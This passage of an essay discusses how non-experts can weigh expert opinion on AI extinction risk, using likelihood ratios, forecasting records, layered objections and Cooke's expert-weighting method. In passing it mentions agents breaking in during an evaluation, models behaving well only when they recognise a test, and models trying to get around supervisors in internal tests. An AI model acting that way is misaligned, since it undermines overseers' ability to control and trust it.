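| There was a 70% chance he would warn whatever he believed, because he gains from it | 88% | 76% | 1.16 | 22% |
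| A journalist asked 50 prizewinners and quoted one who was worried | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 1.00 | 20% |
| He gave his honest opinion although it would cost him a lot | 30% | 5% | 6 | 60% |

In the second row, he warns for his own benefit 70% of the time and gives his honest opinion the other 30%. The chance of a warning is then 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 88% if the risk is high and 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 76% if it is low. The stronger his interest, the closer the ratio of these two chances gets to one, and the less his warning should move her. In the third row, all 50 prizewinners could be honest, but if each decides independently, at least one will almost certainly be worried even when the risk is low. Because the journalist chose which one to quote, even an accurate quotation carries almost no information about the risk.

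The same calculation applies when an equally honest prizewinner says there is no danger. If he is three times as likely to say so when the risk is low as when it is high, the reader should return to the 20% she started with. This is roughly the position of someone who hears only that Hinton is worried and LeCun isn't.

In a New York Times column, the computer scientist Cal Newport argued that alarming talk from AI leaders doesn't show that they have seen evidence the public hasn't, because many of them come from the rationalist community, where people always talk about AI that way. The journalist Jesse Singal replies in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that the community's oddness is no reason to discount its claims, though he discloses that he donates to effective altruist causes and knows some of the people involved. Both have a point, and a likelihood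 ratio would have made their dispute clearer. If rationalists would sound alarmed whether the risk was high or low, their alarm has a ratio near one. But readers can still examine their arguments, whose soundness doesn't depend on who makes them. Newport also compared the rationalists unfavourably with Jensen Huang, but Huang's company sells AI chips, so he would probably sound calm however high the risk was.

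### Long engagement without a degree

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, attended neither high school nor university, but he has been writing about the dangers of superhuman AI for more than two decades, longer than almost anyone else. A degree in machine learning would show that he understood how to train models, but not that he could tell whether a superintelligence would kill everyone. His lack of a degree therefore matters less than a surgeon's lack of a medical degree would.

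Several things count in Yudkowsky's favour. He first wanted to build superhuman AI as fast as possible and later changed his mind, so fear of AI can't have been his reason for taking up the subject. Highly credentialed people have taken his ideas seriously, including Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who discuss them in the standard AI textbook. In Goldman's terms, they have assessed him much as an examiner would. He has also had some success as a forecaster. In early 2022 he gave AI at least a 16% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the safety researcher Paul Christiano gave it 8%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, which favours Yudkowsky's view over Christiano's by about two to one.

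Yudkowsky's older forecasts are less impressive. Around 2001, his institute expected to create an AI that surpassed humans between 2005 and 2020, most likely about 2008 or 2010. His defenders point out that he was in his early twenties and has since rejected much of what he believed then. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argued in 2022 that these early mistakes should still count because they were confident forecasts of dramatic change, like the ones Yudkowsky makes now. For many years, Yudkowsky also expected powerful AI to come more from new theoretical insights than from ever larger neural networks. He has published mostly on web forums and in books, where editors don't require him to answer sceptical reviewers.

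Yudkowsky's long study of AI risk makes him worth reading, but his confidence is the hardest thing to accept on trust. He and Nate Soares claim that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, everyone will die. Many others have studied the same arguments for years, and the AI safety leaders surveyed in 2026 gave a median probability of 25% for extinction or disempowerment. Their estimate didn't assume that anyone would build such a system, so it isn't directly comparable to his claim, but few of them seem as certain as he is. A reader who trusts Yudkowsky because of his years of study should trust these people for the same reason, so those years don't make near-certainty reasonable.

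### Whether someone knows the replies

The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) realized that he hadn't properly thought about AI extinction risk. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, he divides debates like this one into layers. The bottom layer contains the objections that occur to people when they first hear a claim, the next contains the standard replies, the one after that contains the replies to those, and so on. He finds it disheartening when people who deny climate change repeat a first-layer argument whose answer they could find in seconds, and he admits that until recently he was doing the same with AI extinction.

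In January 2025 Gowers recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, which never appeared. Gowers thinks this was probably because he had offered little beyond first-layer arguments, though he also had trouble with the sound. His main argument was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill people. He had also avoided reading about the subject because he was afraid of what it might oblige him to do. He wondered whether, if he came to believe that AI had a 30% chance of killing everyone within five years, he could look his young grandson in the face without trying hard to prevent it. He has now read Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which he found better than he expected, and joined the scientific advisory panel of an AI safety institute for mathematicians. He still doesn't argue for any particular level of risk.

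Gowers wasn't worried, but his opinion was weak evidence because he hadn't examined the question. Someone who didn't know this might have found his opinion reassuring because he was a brilliant mathematician.

An outsider can often tell how far a speaker has followed the argument by tracing one objection through several replies. One common objection is that AI has no wants. The usual reply is that a chess program can beat a person without wanting anything, since it only has to pick moves that lead to a win. A sceptic can answer that a chess program never leaves the chessboard or resists being switched off. Someone who is worried may then point to the 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents, and the sceptic may reply that those agents were trying to do well in an evaluation, not to gain power over people. An outsider can notice that a commentator has stopped at the first step without knowing who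 is right.

Worried people can be stuck in the first layer too, for example if they argue only that AI will be smarter than humans and must therefore defeat them. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* is useful for testing them. It divides the argument into steps, such as that superhuman systems will probably pursue goals and that those goals will probably be very bad for humans, and raises objections. A worried expert should be able to say which objection she finds most serious and how she would answer it.

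### Pinker, Alexander and their old predictions

The psychologist Steven Pinker and the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander both lack credentials in AI. In September 2026, Alexander was annoyed by Pinker's social media posts about AI risk and challenged him to a public debate with an audience vote. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, calling such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool" and asking whether people shouldn't bet on verifiable predictions rather than on who can persuade an audience.

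Alexander agreed that in-person debates are a bad way to find the truth, and replied in writing. Pinker had argued that intelligence is not a single quantity that can grow without limit, because any system is good at some problems and bad at others and can only learn about the world through observation and experiment. Alexander answered that each generation of language models has been better than the last at almost everything, and that a cruise ship is bigger than a person even though "big" is a vague word.

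He also listed Pinker's past doubts about AI progress, from 2019, 2022 and 2023. In 2022, language models sometimes failed to add one trophy to two. Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 did the sum easily. In 2023, Pinker pointed out that models couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that AI would improve exponentially. Pinker has since admitted that he underestimated how capable language models would become and how reckless AI companies would be, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*.

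These mistakes are a good reason to distrust Pinker the next time he says that AI won't be able to do something. They are a much weaker reason to reject his claim that doomsday scenarios confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate, because none of the failed predictions tested it. Alexander also chose which predictions to quote. For a fair comparison, both men would have to answer the same questions in advance, and somebody would have to count all the answers.

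Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, later turned to Alexander's own forecasts, beginning with *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander helped write in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In November 2026 Pinker remarked that 2027, which the scenario's authors had called the most likely year, was only six weeks away. But the killings in the scenario happen in mid-2030, and the authors' median dates were somewhat later than 2027, so an uneventful 2027 would count against their forecast of rapid progress but would be little evidence about extinction. Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three, but he gave no date, so nobody can score that forecast.

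Pinker dismissed such odds as "moods with decimal points", as quoted in Robbins's (2026) satire *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*. The piece, written in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand, awards Pinker the win by two and a half points to one. It also notes that both Pinker and Alexander consider AI dangerous and want governments to regulate it without banning it. Anyone who followed the exchange only to see who won could easily have missed this agreement.

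### Fluent mistakes

Goldman separates the main questions in a field from questions about the evidence and about what prominent researchers think of that evidence. A person can know the evidence and the debate thoroughly, including the reply to every objection, and still give wrong answers to the main questions. Asking someone to follow an objection through several rounds of replies tests their knowledge of the evidence and the debate much better than it tests whether they are right about the main questions.

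Nineteenth-century phrenologists, who claimed to read people's characters from the shapes of their skulls, had an answer to every objection. If a gentle man had a large bump for destructiveness, they could say that an even larger one for benevolence kept it under control. A close-knit community may keep improving its answers for decades because its members mostly practise on each other, and safety researchers and AI company staff are both at risk of this.

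An outsider can protect herself a little by asking whether a reply makes a prediction, because a reply that fits every possible result shows only that the speaker is good at replying. For example, "The model behaves well only because it recognises the test" sounds like an excuse that could explain away any result. But if a safety researcher adds that the same model will behave worse once engineers suppress its ability to recognise tests, other people can check that.

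### Testing experts before weighting them

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to weight experts by their performance instead of their reputation. Scientists have used it to assess nuclear accidents, volcanoes and melting ice sheets. Each expert answers the questions being studied and a set of test questions from the same field, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each quantity, she gives three values, which she thinks the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

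If there are 20 test questions, a well-calibrated expert should find about one true answer below her low value, nine between low and middle, nine between middle and high, and one above her high value. Cooke's calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. Let *sᵢ* be the share of true answers that fell in each of the four ranges and *pᵢ* the share that should have (5%, 45%, 45% and 5%). For N questions, the method calculates:

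2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

It then calculates the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom would be at least this large. Suppose one expert's four ranges contain 2, 9, 8 and 1 of the 20 true answers. The formula gives about 0.9, and her score is 0.83. An overconfident colleague's counts are 4, 6, 6 and 4, so eight answers fall in his two outer ranges. The formula gives about 12.4, and his score is 0.006.

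Someone could get a good calibration score by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the method multiplies that score by a second one that rewards narrow ranges. The second score usually varies much less between experts than the calibration score does, so an overconfident expert will get almost no weight, even if he has won prizes. Experts below a certain calibration score get no weight.

In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke tested whether weighting experts by performance works better than weighting them equally. For each of 33 studies, they calculated the weights from 80% of the test questions and compared the two methods on the remaining 20%. Performance weights did better in 26 studies, a result that would occur only about once in 1,500 times if the methods were equally good. The comparison combined calibration with precision, and the advantage came from precision. The performance-weighted ranges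 were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones, but somewhat less well calibrated. In an earlier check by the decision analyst Robert Clemen, performance weights did better in only 9 of 14 studies, which would happen by luck about one time in five.

For AI, the test questions would have to be hard for the experts and closely related to the steps of the extinction argument. AI companies have many suitable unpublished results, such as how often a new model tried to get around its supervisors in internal tests, or how many days it took staff to notice. An independent organisation could collect these figures and ask experts to estimate them before publication. Questions about institutions could come from the archives of other industries, for instance how many months passed between a serious chemical accident and the first binding rule after it. Hinton, LeCun, Yudkowsky and Pinker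 could all take the same test.

The organisers should calculate separate weights for each step, since an expert who estimates model behaviour well may know little about regulators. Even then, they couldn't write a closely related test question for whether humans would regain control from a superintelligence, so the weights for that step would have to come from more ordinary questions. Nobody knows how well skill at those carries over. Cooke's method would therefore be most useful for identifying famous people who are badly overconfident about matters that anyone can check.

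### Deferring or judging for oneself

The main argument for deferring is that laypeople usually do badly when they try to settle technical disputes themselves. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls such attempts "extremely unpromising" because experts' training gives them a significant advantage. Gowers had better training in abstract argument than nearly anyone, and he still relied on first-layer objections for years. Most people have less time than he does and will find it harder to notice when they have stopped reasoning too early. However, the paper also questions whether judging the experts instead, as Goldman suggests, will reliably leave a novice with a better justified opinion.

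Readers who prefer to judge for themselves can ask why an expert's opinion counts as evidence. Mizrahi questions the usual assumption that it does in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*. A pharmacist's advice is evidence because it has worked many times before, but no forecast of AI extinction has that kind of track record. Some steps in the argument also need little technical training. Someone who has worked in a large company may have a good idea of whether managers would delay a profitable product while a competitor was about to release one.

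A layperson has more reason to defer to safety researchers on experimental results that other teams have repeated than on the chance of extinction, where their training gives them much less of an advantage over her. But they know objections and replies that she hasn't thought of, so she should read those arguments before trusting her own answer.
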